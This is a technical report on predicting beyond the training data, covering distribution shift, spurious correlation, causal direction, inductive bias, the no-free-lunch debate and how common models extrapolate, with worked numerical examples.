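# Predicting beyond the training data: extrapolation, spurious correlation and the role of prior knowledge

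## What it means to predict beyond the data

Predicting beyond the training data means applying a model to cases unlike the examples it was trained on. For instance, a flood model might be used to predict the effects of a storm larger than any on record, or a hospital might install a diagnostic system trained on another hospital's scans. Statisticians call this extrapolation, and machine-learning researchers mostly call it out-of-distribution generalisation. The training examples constrain the model's predictions for similar cases. For other cases, the predictions depend on assumptions, some chosen by the modeller and some built into the fitting method.

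### The usual guarantee and its condition

Supervised learning fits a function to examples with known answers. Each example pairs an input $x$, such as a photograph, with a target $y$, such as the name of the animal in it. A loss function $\ell$ scores how wrong a prediction is. The standard method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), takes a set $\mathcal F$ of candidate models and picks the one with the lowest average loss on the $n$ training examples:

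$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

A low average on old examples is useful only if it carries over to new ones. Suppose that every training example comes independently from one probability distribution $P$, the training distribution. For a single model fixed in advance, the error rate on the examples then settles near the true error rate under $P$, much as a poll settles near the electorate's opinion. ERM picks its model after seeing the examples, so a guarantee has to cover all the candidates at once. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, gives the simplest version, for a finite number $|\mathcal F|$ of classifiers. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate's training error lies within

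$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal F|)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its error under $P$. For a million candidates, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$ this comes to about 0.03. A model that misclassifies 5% of the training examples will therefore, with 95% confidence, misclassify at most about 8% of new examples from $P$.

The guarantee holds only for new examples from $P$. Zhao describes the shared distribution as a contract that deployment often breaks. Write $Q$ for the distribution that the model meets in use, and $R_P$ and $R_Q$ for its expected loss under each. Then

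$$R_Q(f)=R_P(f)+\Delta_{P\to Q}(f)$$

and the guarantee covers only the first term on the right. More examples from $P$ sharpen the estimate of $R_P$ and give no bound on $\Delta$. Any difference between $P$ and $Q$ is a distribution shift. An input from $P$ is in-distribution, and an input from a different distribution is out-of-distribution (OOD).

General bounds on the OOD error help only when the shift is small. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) explain in *Into the danger zone* that these bounds typically add a penalty for the distance between $P$ and $Q$ to the in-distribution error. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, and each side is stretched by a length $s$. The distance grows like $s\sqrt d$, so with 100 input variables a stretch of only 10% gives a distance of around 1, as long as the original side. More training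 examples do not remove this penalty. Adcock and colleagues then prove that much stronger assumptions about the smoothness of the target function allow accurate prediction well outside the original cube, with an error that does shrink as examples accumulate. No finite set of examples can confirm those assumptions.

### Kinds of shift

In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but the relation between input and target, $P(Y\mid X)$, stays the same. Suppose a model that predicts braking distance is trained mostly on dry summer roads and then used in autumn, when many roads are wet. The physics is unchanged, but most of the model's predictions are now for conditions that were rare in its training data.

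In concept shift, the relation between inputs and output changes. After a rise in interest rates, the same flat sells for less, but a model trained only on sales from before the rise, however many there are, will still predict the old price.

A new input can also lie outside the support of $P$, the set of inputs that can occur under $P$, so training data drawn from $P$ could never contain it. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, study a case from drug discovery in which laboratories test each drug alone but the goal is to predict the effect of two together. The training data include the individual doses but never the combination.

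Zhao lists other cases, such as label shift, in which the frequency of the targets changes but the distribution of inputs for each target does not. For example, an epidemic can make a disease more common without altering its symptoms. Real shifts often mix several kinds. Classifying a shift as one kind also assumes that some part of the distribution is stable, and that assumption may be wrong. New inputs can reveal that the inputs have changed, but checking that $P(Y\mid X)$ has stayed the same also requires new targets.

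### Interpolation, extrapolation and the convex hull

With one input variable, a prediction between the smallest and largest training values is interpolation, and a prediction outside them is extrapolation. For several variables, the usual definition replaces the interval with the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points (with non-negative weights that sum to one). In the plane, the hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) distinguishes a further case, hyperpolation, which is prediction in a direction in which the training data never varied. An example is a prediction for a point off the line when all the training points lie on one line in a plane.

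The hull stops being a useful boundary when there are many variables. Suppose there are 100 training points whose features vary independently. On any one feature, a new point falls between the lowest and highest training values with probability 99/101, or about 98%. With 100 features, the probability that it does so on all of them is $(99/101)^{100}$, or about 13.5%. The probability that it falls inside the hull is even lower, because the hull fills only part of the box defined by those ranges. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball, which states that as the dimension $d$ grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds about $2^{d/2}/d$. For $d=100$, this is about 11 trillion points.

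Real images behave the same way. A pretrained network represents each picture in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with 512 numbers. Balestriero and colleagues kept a random few of these numbers and measured how many test images lay inside the hull of a million training images. The share was 90% with 10 numbers, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. They concluded that working models extrapolate nearly all the time, and that being outside the hull is a poor predictor of error, since such models are often accurate.

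Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that Balestriero and colleagues had measured in the wrong space, because images have many pixels but vary in far fewer ways. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the 128 activities in the last hidden layer of small image classifiers to 4 or 8 numbers, and in that space most test images lay inside the training hull. Compression can create such a result artificially. Balestriero and colleagues show that popular methods for drawing data in two dimensions make the corners of a hypercube appear to lie among one another, though no corner is inside the hull of the rest. But the classifiers did about as well when Bonnasse-Gahot reconstructed the activities from the compressed numbers, so the compression had kept the information needed for classification, at least for two small image collections.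 Even in the compressed space, closeness to training points tracked accuracy better than being inside the hull did.

Neither side, then, finds the hull very useful as a warning sign. From here on, extrapolation means prediction for inputs outside the support of the training distribution. On this definition, a new photograph from the same source as the training set is in-distribution, even though it almost certainly lies outside the hull. The opposite happens in the drug example, where trials of each drug alone put the data on two axes. A quarter dose of each drug together lies inside the hull of those points but outside the support, because no trial gave a mixture. An input is outside the support if the process behind the training data could not have produced it, and judging that requires knowing how people collected the data. In practice the line is not sharp, because a region inside the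 support with very few examples can cause much the same difficulty as a region outside it.

### Spurious correlation

A model can also fail on inputs that look ordinary. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial image tagger photographs of cows. It labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. Its top five labels for a cow on a beach included water and seashore but no animal. Most photographs of cows contain grass, so a model can score well in training by detecting the grass, which is often easier to learn than the animal.

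Beery and colleagues used wildlife cameras, each fixed in one place, to measure how new surroundings affect a classifier. Each camera is an environment, meaning a source of data with its own distribution. A classifier trained on pictures from ten cameras misidentified 19% of the animals in pictures taken on other days by the same cameras, and 41% in pictures from nine new cameras in the same region. When the researchers cropped the pictures to the animal, the errors fell to 8% and 20%. The error rate still more than doubled at new cameras, so scenery cannot be the whole explanation. Lighting and camera type also differed.

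Larger and newer models have a milder form of this weakness. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested models that take both images and text. Qwen3.5 (2026) recognised everyday objects in 97% of photographs that contained a typical accompanying object and in 86% of those that didn't. These figures use the accompanying object found to have the largest effect for each kind of object, so the average effect would be smaller.

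Researchers agree that the grass is a spurious cue but disagree about why. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. For *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) read 287 machine-learning papers and found a causal definition in only 12. In 126 papers, researchers objected that the correlation fails to generalise, and in 104 that it is irrelevant to the task. Others objected that a human would not use it or that it does harm, and many papers gave more than one reason.

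Definitions of spurious correlation differ in what they cover. Bell and Wang point out that the brightness of the night helps predict the range of the tide because both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so the correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense, but it is stable and useful. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) counts background, texture and secondary objects as non-essential features, which requires deciding what is essential. Under the purely statistical definition in *UNMASK* (2026), a work on text classifiers, an attribute $a$ and a label $y$ form a spurious pair if $P(Y=y\mid A=a)\neq P(Y=y)$ in the training data. This formula alone would make the cow's horns a spurious attribute as well as the grass.

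This report calls a correlation between an input feature and the target spurious if it holds in the training data but fails under the shift in question. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) uses nearly the same wording. Under this definition, whether a correlation is spurious depends on the shift. Grass is a spurious cue for cows if the model will be used on pictures of cows on beaches, but a good one if it will be used on next year's pictures of the same pastures. Anyone who calls a correlation spurious therefore has to name the shift, which Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely do.

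### Cause, prior knowledge and Bayes' rule

The difference between correlation and cause is a difference between seeing and doing. $P(Y\mid X=x)$ is the distribution of $Y$ among cases where $X$ happens to equal $x$. $P(Y\mid do(X=x))$ is its distribution when someone sets $X$ to $x$. For night-time brightness $X$ and tidal range $Y$,

$$P(Y\mid do(X=x))=P(Y)\quad\text{although}\quad P(Y\mid X=x)\neq P(Y)$$

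since floodlights on a harbour do not move the sea. A causal feature is an input whose value, if someone changed it, would change the target. An ordinary training set records no such interventions, so causal claims need an experiment or further assumptions.

Prior knowledge is whatever one knows about a problem apart from the training examples: that a concentration cannot be negative, say, or that a larger dose never has a smaller effect. One way to use it is to add to the average training loss a penalty $\Omega(f)$ that is large for models which contradict it,

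$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f(x_i),y_i)+\lambda\,\Omega(f)$$

where the number $\lambda$ sets how much the knowledge counts against the data.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer one of several models that fit the data equally well. Every method has one, including those to which nobody deliberately added any knowledge. In many simple cases it amounts to keeping some quantity $B$ as small as a perfect fit allows:

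$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f}\ B(f)\quad\text{subject to } f(x_i)=y_i \text{ for all } i$$

Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and the only training example is the input $(1,2)$ with target 5. Any weights with $w_1+2w_2=5$ fit it exactly. Results that Zhao sets out imply that gradient descent (repeated small steps that lower the loss), if it starts from zero, ends at the weights with the smallest sum of squares, here $(1,2)$. If the programmer instead writes each weight as the square of another number and starts close to zero, gradient descent approaches the non-negative weights with the smallest sum, $(0,\,2.5)$. For the new input $(1,0)$, the first fit predicts 1 and the second predicts 0, even though the data and the loss were the same.

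Bayes' rule makes the preference explicit. A prior $p(f)$ is a probability distribution over models, stated before the data $D$ are seen, and the rule turns it into a posterior:

$$p(f\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid f)\,p(f)}{p(D)}$$

If two models give the data the same probability, the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their priors. In an example from Ord, scientists measure the curve $\cos\sqrt{x^2+400}$ along a line and want to infer the surface it was cut from. A circular ripple, $\cos\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$, matches the measurements if the line lies at $y=20$, and so does a corrugated sheet that repeats the same curve at every $y$. But at $(0,0)$ the ripple has height 1 and the sheet about 0.41. Ord prefers the ripple because its formula is simpler. This preference is a prior, since measurements along the line can't distinguish between the two surfaces.

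The report therefore starts with what the training data cannot determine, then turns to what the chosen model predicts by default in those cases and which spurious correlations it uses. Causal knowledge and data from several environments can together help in choosing better features. Further knowledge can be added through the model's design, pretraining on broad data, or a Bayesian prior. Any of this knowledge may be wrong, so the report next covers how to recognise a bad prior, limit the damage, and test predictions beyond the training range. It then applies these steps to forecasts of storms and heat more extreme than any on record, and ends by weighing the evidence.

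## Working out what the training data cannot settle

When models that fit the training data equally well make different predictions for a new case, the training data cannot determine which prediction is right. Choosing between them requires an assumption or more data.

### Grue and the red pixel

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the problem in 1946 with an invented colour word, *grue*. In the version given by Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, an object is grue if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far has been green, which fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses predict different colours from 2030 onwards.

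We can't use simplicity to choose between hypotheses until we have chosen a vocabulary in which to measure it. Grue seems contrived because its definition mentions a date, but Goodman pointed out that the definition of green does too in a different vocabulary. Let *bleen* mean blue until 2030 and green afterwards. People who grew up with grue and bleen as their basic colour words would define "green" as "grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards". *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes the same point about machine learning, where the choice of language is part of the inductive bias.

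Aaronson and colleagues give a modern version. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photograph. Let $x$ be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let $y$ be 0 if the pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The network could learn $x$ or $x$ XOR $y$, which equals 1 when exactly one of $x$ and $y$ is 1.

| Photograph | Answer under $x$ | Answer under $x$ XOR $y$ |
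|---|---|---|
| Cat, red pixel (in training) | cat | cat |
| Dog, red pixel (in training) | dog | dog |
| Cat, yellow pixel (new) | cat | dog |
| Dog, yellow pixel (new) | dog | cat |

A neural network can represent both rules with almost equal ease, but nobody seriously expects a real network to learn the XOR rule here. The usual guarantee for ERM can't explain why, since both rules have zero training error, so the explanation has to come from the network's inductive bias.

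### Two formulas through the same points

The same thing happens with numbers. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, compare $x^2$ with $4^{x-1}$:

| $x$ | $x^2$ | $4^{x-1}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 16 |
| 10 | 100 | 262,144 |

Measurements of $y=1$ at $x=1$ and $y=4$ at $x=2$ fit both $y=x^2$ and $y=3x-2$, so they can't settle which formula is right. They also fit $y=x^2+c(x-1)(x-2)$ for every value of $c$. At $x=10$ this formula gives $100+72c$, which is 28 when $c=-1$ and 1,000 when $c=12.5$. The two measurements are therefore compatible with any value at $x=10$.

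One way to check whether the data settle a prediction is to write down a rival model that fits the data about as well and that an expert would not dismiss, then compute what both models predict for the case in question. If the two predictions would lead to different decisions, the data have not settled the matter. If they would lead to the same decision, the matter may still be open, because there may be rivals that nobody thought of.

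### How far more data would help

A third measurement, at $x=1.5$, would separate $x^2$ from $4^{x-1}$ if the instrument could tell 2.25 from 2. Aguilar and colleagues give a bound for the general case. Two candidate functions are on the table, and one of them produced the data. All $n$ training inputs come from some limited range, the window. Inside the window, the two functions differ by $\varepsilon$ (the root-mean-square gap), and each measurement has Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then no procedure that uses only these data can guarantee, whichever candidate is true, a probability of choosing correctly above

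$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The limit applies to every selection method, including cross-validation, in which the modeller repeatedly fits on part of the data and scores on the rest.

The formula can be derived geometrically. Each candidate's predictions at the $n$ inputs form a point in $n$-dimensional space. The average squared gap between the predictions is $\varepsilon^2$, so the two points lie about $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$ apart. Noise moves the measurements away from the true point, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The best procedure chooses the point nearer to the measurements, so it errs only if noise moves them more than halfway towards the wrong point. Half the distance is $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon/2$, and dividing it by $\sigma$ gives the number inside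 $\Phi$.

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\sigma=0.2$ and 400 points, the argument of $\Phi$ is $20\times0.01/0.4=0.5$, so the best guarantee is $\Phi(0.5)$, or about 69%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With 40,000 points the argument is 5, $\Phi(5)$ is 0.9999997, and the bound is no longer a practical limit. More data helps here because the candidates differ slightly inside the window. Halving the gap between them quadruples the number of points needed for the same guarantee.

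If the gap is exactly zero, the bound is $\Phi(0)=50\%$ for every $n$. For example, one model of flood damage behind a dike might predict no damage at any water level, while another predicts damage only above the top of the dike, growing rapidly as the water rises. Both models fit records of lower floods perfectly, and they would also fit a thousand more years of such records. Observations from just above the top would quickly distinguish them. The section on testing returns to data of this kind.

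Between these extremes, some gaps are tiny but not zero. Aguilar and colleagues compare the sine function with its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial, a polynomial approximation around zero. The two differ by only 0.0016 between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, so with noise of 0.2, a 90% guarantee of telling them apart would take at least 100,000 points. Between $\pi$ and $3\pi$, they differ by about 230.

The bound is less decisive in ordinary cases than one might conclude from these numbers. Between $x=1$ and $x=2$, the gap between $x^2$ and $4^{x-1}$ is about 0.19, so with noise of 0.2, about 25 evenly spread measurements are enough to identify the right formula about 99% of the time. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that in their experiments with these function pairs, the data were good enough for the bound to impose no limit. But the calculation applies only when the modeller already has the two candidates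 and knows that one of them is right. Modellers usually don't have such a list, and for any set of noisy measurements there are other candidates with a smaller gap.

### The direction of cause

With cause and effect, the gap can be exactly zero even when the data cover every value of interest. Suppose an agronomist records the amount of fertiliser $X$ and the crop yield $Y$ on many fields. Both variables are rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, they follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and their correlation is 0.8. Fertiliser may raise the yield. It may also be that farmers spend more on fertiliser for the fields that yield well anyway. In equations:

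$$X\to Y:\quad Y=0.8X+U,\qquad\qquad Y\to X:\quad X=0.8Y+V$$

Here $U$ and $V$ are Gaussian noise with variance 0.36, $U$ is independent of $X$, and $V$ is independent of $Y$. In each model both variables have variance $0.64+0.36=1$ and the correlation is 0.8. Means, variances and correlation determine a two-variable Gaussian distribution, so the two models generate data with the same distribution, and data from more fields cannot distinguish them.

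For predicting the yield of a field where a farmer happened to use $X=2$, the direction doesn't matter, because both models give an expected yield of 1.6. It matters when the agronomist decides what to apply:

$$E[Y\mid do(X=2)]=1.6\ \text{ if } X\to Y,\qquad E[Y\mid do(X=2)]=0\ \text{ if } Y\to X$$

If yield drives fertiliser use, an agronomist who chooses the fertiliser level breaks that link, and the predicted yield stays at its average of 0. The prediction is also 0 if good soil explains both variables and fertiliser does nothing. If an unmeasured common cause operates alongside a direct effect, the correlation can be 0.8 whatever the size of the direct effect, even if fertiliser reduces yield.

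A small experiment can distinguish between the two explanations, although data from a million observed fields could not. Suppose the agronomist picks 25 fields at random and applies $X=2$ to each. If fertiliser raises yield as in the equation, the average yield will be near 1.6, with a standard error of 0.12. If yield drives fertiliser use, the average will be near 0, with a standard error of 0.2.

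When an experiment is impossible, an assumption has to take its place, such as one about the noise. Let $X$ and $U$ be two independent coin tosses, each scored $+1$ or $-1$, and let $Y=X+U$, so that $X$ causes $Y$ and $U$ is the noise. In the reverse direction, the best linear prediction of $X$ from $Y$ is $0.5Y$. When $Y=2$, $X$ must be 1 and the prediction is exact. When $Y=0$, $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and the prediction is off by 1. The error depends on $Y$, so no linear model with independent noise fits in the reverse direction. An analyst who assumes that the true mechanism is linear with independent noise can therefore infer the causal direction from the data, provided that the noise is not Gaussian. The data cannot confirm that assumption, because a reverse mechanism whose noise varies with $Y$ would generate the same data.

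Another kind of assumption concerns the causal graph, the diagram of which variables affect which. Suppose the agronomist is confident that the distance to the nearest depot influences how much fertiliser a farmer buys and has no other connection with yield. If fertiliser raises yield, fields far from a depot will yield less, whereas if yield drives fertiliser use, distance and yield will be unrelated. The agronomist can now use the data to tell which is true, but only by relying on an assumption about depots that did not come from the data.

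### When a guarantee is possible

Theorists have also worked out when a rule learned from one distribution must do well on another. Suppose a classifier predicts whether a car can stop in time. Wet roads make up 2% of its training examples and 40% of the cases in use, and nothing else changes. The classifier errs on only 0.5% of training cases, but if all those errors fall on wet roads, it gets a quarter of the wet-road cases wrong. Its error rate in use is then $0.4\times0.25=10\%$, twenty times its training error rate.

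The factor of twenty comes from the wet roads' share of training divided by their share in use, $0.02/0.4=0.05$. Aaronson and colleagues use a general version of this number called the weight ratio. For a training distribution $P$ and a distribution in use $Q$, it is

$$\rho(\eta)=\inf_{E:\,Q(E)\ge\eta}\frac{P(E)}{Q(E)}$$

Among all sets $E$ of inputs that make up at least a share $\eta$ of the cases in use, the formula picks out the one that training under-represents most. If the ratio is 0.05, a learner needs roughly twenty times as many examples to guarantee an error rate of $\eta$ in use. If at least a share $\eta$ of the inputs under $Q$ can never occur under $P$, the ratio is 0 and the guarantee no longer holds. The red-pixel task looks easy, but its ratio is 0 because every new photograph has a yellow pixel.

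Aaronson and colleagues therefore add an assumption: the true rule is sparse, meaning that it depends on at most $k$ of the $p$ input features. Suppose the learner considers only such rules and finds one that fits all $n$ training examples, and that

$$n\ \ge\ C\,\frac{d+k\ln p}{\eta}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta\eta}$$

Here $C$ is a constant and $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the rules are for a fixed choice of $k$ features. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. The term $k\ln p$ arises from not knowing which features matter. It grows slowly with $p$: for ten relevant features among a million it is about 138, and for ten among a trillion about 276. With probability at least $1-\delta$, any rule that fits the examples then has an error rate of at most $\eta$, both on new cases from $P$ and under every $Q$ that matches $P$ on the features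 used by the true rule or the learned rule. All other features may change in any way.

The result follows because whether the learned rule and the true rule disagree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If those features have the same joint distribution under $P$ and $Q$, disagreement is equally likely under both. A weight ratio of $r$ on those features is enough even without an exact match, but learning then requires roughly $1/r$ times as many examples.

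It would not be enough for the true rule's features alone to have the same distribution in training and in use. Suppose the true rule is $x_1$, and a second feature $x_2$ is always 0 in training. The rule $x_1$ XOR $x_2$ then fits every training example. If $x_2$ is always 1 in use, that rule is always wrong, even though the distribution of $x_1$ has not changed. A practitioner can check whether the distribution of the learned rule's features has shifted, but cannot do the same for the true rule, because its features are unknown. Half of the theorem's condition therefore remains an assumption. Sometimes the true rule involves a feature that never varied in training. For example, water shrinks as it cools to about 4°C, then expands as it cools further. A sparse model fitted to data from warm water would miss the reversal.

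If emeralds are described by their kind and the date, the rule that they are green uses only the kind, while the rule that they are grue uses both features. A learner restricted to one-feature rules will therefore learn "green". Goodman's reply still applies, because if grue and bleen are the basic features, the "grue" rule uses one feature and the "green" rule uses two. Aaronson and colleagues accept this and assume that experience arrives already divided into distinguished features, such as separate channels for sight and sound. They also prove a version for rules that depend on a few weighted sums of the features, which removes the dependence on one particular set of coordinates. That version does not answer Goodman, because recoding green as grue is not a weighted sum.

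Aaronson and colleagues also tried sparsity on American census data. They trained models on 81,451 Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and tested them on 58,797 Texans. A penalty controlled how many of the 711 input columns a model could use. On held-out Californians, a model using about 100 columns had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 87.5%, and one using about 700 had 87.6%. These results gave no reason to prefer the sparser model, but on the Texans it scored 86.8% and the other scored 77.3%. The experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests it. The theorem's condition concerns the columns jointly, but the researchers compared the two states one column at a time, and they did not know which columns the true rule uses.

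Earlier theory penalises the distance between $P$ and $Q$, as the general bounds in the first section do. In research on domain adaptation, which Shai Ben-David and colleagues began to put on a theoretical footing in 2006, the bound has three terms:

$$R_Q(f)\ \le\ R_P(f)+\text{discrepancy}(P,Q)+\lambda$$

The discrepancy measures how well the candidate rules can distinguish the two distributions, and $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that any single candidate achieves on both. In the red-pixel example, a rule that uses only the pixel separates old photographs from new ones perfectly, so the discrepancy is as large as it can be and the bound is useless. The pixel does not matter in the sparsity theorem as long as neither the true rule nor the learned one uses it. $\lambda$ is also a problem, because estimating it requires targets from $Q$.

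Aaronson and colleagues cite impossibility results from 2010 showing that no guarantee exists without some assumption about how the two distributions are related. According to *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), methods for domain adaptation typically need data from the new distribution, or assume that its support lies inside the training support, or assume a causal structure. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) derives an error bound for predicting a physical system's behaviour beyond a phase transition, where the supports do not overlap at all. The bound needs no labels from beyond the transition, but it relies on an assumption about the class of functions and is informative only if some function in the class describes the system on both sides. The estimators of Adcock and colleagues likewise require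 smoothness and an estimate of the region where the new inputs will lie.

### Training sets that never show the difference

Even an infinite training set can lack information the learner needs. In *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove two theorems about this for yes-or-no rules on an infinite list of possible inputs, such as the whole numbers. If there are finitely many candidate rules and the training distribution can produce every input, then enough examples will bring the error as low as desired, whatever distribution the learner faces in use. This is because any two candidates differ on some input, which sampling will eventually reach.

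Without full support, this can fail for any set of three or more candidates. Suppose the candidate rules are "no number qualifies", "multiples of ten qualify" and "odd numbers qualify", and the training examples never include a multiple of ten. The learner sees infinitely many different numbers and can soon rule out the odd-number rule if it is false, but it can never distinguish "none" from "multiples of ten". Such a training distribution always exists. With only two possible labels, at least two of any three rules must agree at every input, so over infinitely many inputs some pair must agree infinitely often. A learner trained only on the inputs where that pair agrees cannot tell the two rules apart. Yang and colleagues show that for such a distribution there is a fixed error level that every learner exceeds with probability at least one half for some true rule, however many examples it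 receives.

Another version of the theorem concerns how the inputs are split between training and testing. For any set of at least three rules, and any number $M$, there is a choice of $M$ training inputs after which no learner can identify the true rule in every case. This is a worst case, and in most applications no adversary picks the training data. But the result shows that a guarantee can't depend on the class of models alone. For example, a theorem about training on short sums and testing on longer ones need not carry over to training on easy problems and testing on hard ones, even for the same network.

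### No free lunch and its critics

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates a similar but older and more famous result with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Someone has tasted six kinds and wants to predict whether each of the other two is tasty. There are four possibilities for those two. Whatever the person predicts, both predictions are right in one possibility, one is right in two, and neither is right in the last. Averaged over the four, every method of prediction scores exactly 50%.

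In the 1990s David Wolpert proved general versions of this and concluded that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". In Bayesian terms, the average corresponds to a uniform prior over all possible functions. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains that the posterior is then uniform over all functions that fit the data.

Critics have long objected that a uniform average over all labellings amounts to assuming that the bowls already tasted carry no information about the others, which makes learning impossible. Wolpert replied that anyone who prefers a different average has to justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the uniform average needs a justification just as much, and that Wolpert gave none. They keep the weaker claim, which needs no average, that for every algorithm that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it fails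 and some other algorithm succeeds. ERM also takes a set $\mathcal F$ of candidate models as input, and its guarantee is relative to that set. The modeller supplies the bias explicitly by choosing $\mathcal F$.

Another objection is that real data are not typical of all possible data. The textbook version of the theorem has its worst case when inputs are spread uniformly over all possibilities, and *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) shows that the theorem no longer holds in its original form if the inputs are known to be more concentrated. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make a related argument about labels. The Kolmogorov complexity of a data set is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Of all bit strings of a given length, at most one in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string itself, so a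 uniform average is almost entirely an average over patternless data. Real labels, however, are highly compressible. Goldblum and colleagues found that neural networks also favour simple patterns, including networks designed for images when applied to tables of flight delays, and language models with random weights. They conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can handle very different problems.

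That is a good answer to the claim that all algorithms are equal, but it helps much less with extrapolation, which Goldblum and colleagues treat as a separate issue. Both $x^2$ and $4^{x-1}$ have very short programs. Aguilar and colleagues point out that the sine function and its Taylor polynomial are both smooth and simple, so assuming smoothness or simplicity removes the no-free-lunch problem but does not solve their own problem. Someone who extrapolates has to specify which simple pattern continues and the vocabulary in which it is simple.

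*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* also considers why a preference for simplicity works as well as it does. Part of the reason may be that people choose the categories in a data set, decide what to record and arrange the results. If so, the success of simple models on existing data sets is weaker evidence that they will work on inputs nobody has yet collected or classified.

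## Knowing what a model predicts by default outside its data

If a modeller does not choose how a pattern continues beyond the data, the choice falls to the fitting method. Suppose someone has many nearly exact measurements of $y=x^2$ for inputs between 0 and 2, and wants a prediction at $x=4$, where the true value is 16. All the common kinds of model can fit these data well, but their predictions at $x=4$ differ widely:

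| Model | Default beyond the data | Prediction at $x=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | keeps the value at the edge | about 4 |
| Gaussian process with prior mean zero | returns to zero | close to 0 |
| ReLU network | keeps the slope at the edge | about 12 |
| Polynomial of degree 2 | keeps the curvature | about 16 |
| Polynomial of degree 4 through five points, the middle one off by 0.1 | diverges | 44 or −12 |

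These figures are idealised, and the ranking depends on the example. The quadratic does well because the true function is quadratic. If $y$ had levelled off at 4 beyond $x=2$, the tree's predictions would have been right.

### Trees, polynomials and Gaussian processes

A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether $x$ is above 1.9, and predicts the average target of the training examples with the same answers. Every threshold lies between two training values, so $x=4$ and $x=400$ get the same answers, and the same prediction, as $x=2$. Boosted trees, which add up many small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, also predict a constant beyond their last threshold. Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, add that a tree's predictions can't leave the range of the training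 targets and are often overconfident under distribution shift. To address this, they put a Gaussian process in each leaf and use it for inputs outside that leaf's training data.

A polynomial has the opposite problem. Suppose a polynomial of degree 4 passes through measurements at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and the one at $x=1$ is wrong by $e$. The error changes the prediction at $x=4$ by

$$e\cdot\frac{(4-0)(4-0.5)(4-1.5)(4-2)}{(1-0)(1-0.5)(1-1.5)(1-2)}=280\,e$$

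so an error of 0.1 moves the prediction by 28. At $x=1.75$, inside the data, the same error moves it by only about 0.05. A quadratic through 0, 1 and 2 multiplies an error in the middle measurement by 8 at $x=4$. A higher degree can therefore improve the fit and ruin the extrapolation.

A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel determines how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. In the popular squared-exponential kernel, which the introductory *Gaussian Processes* (2015) describes, the correlation at distance $d$ is $\exp(-d^2/2l^2)$, where $l$ is the length scale. Modellers very often set the prior mean to zero. After one exact measurement $y$, the prediction at distance $d$ is then

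$$y\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2l^2}\right)$$

which is 61% of $y$ at one length scale, 14% at two and 0.03% at four. If $l=0.5$, then $x=4$ is four length scales from the edge of the data, and the measurement $y=4$ at $x=2$ contributes about 0.001. With more measurements the prediction is a weighted sum of such correlations, so it still returns to zero, though more slowly if the length scale is long.

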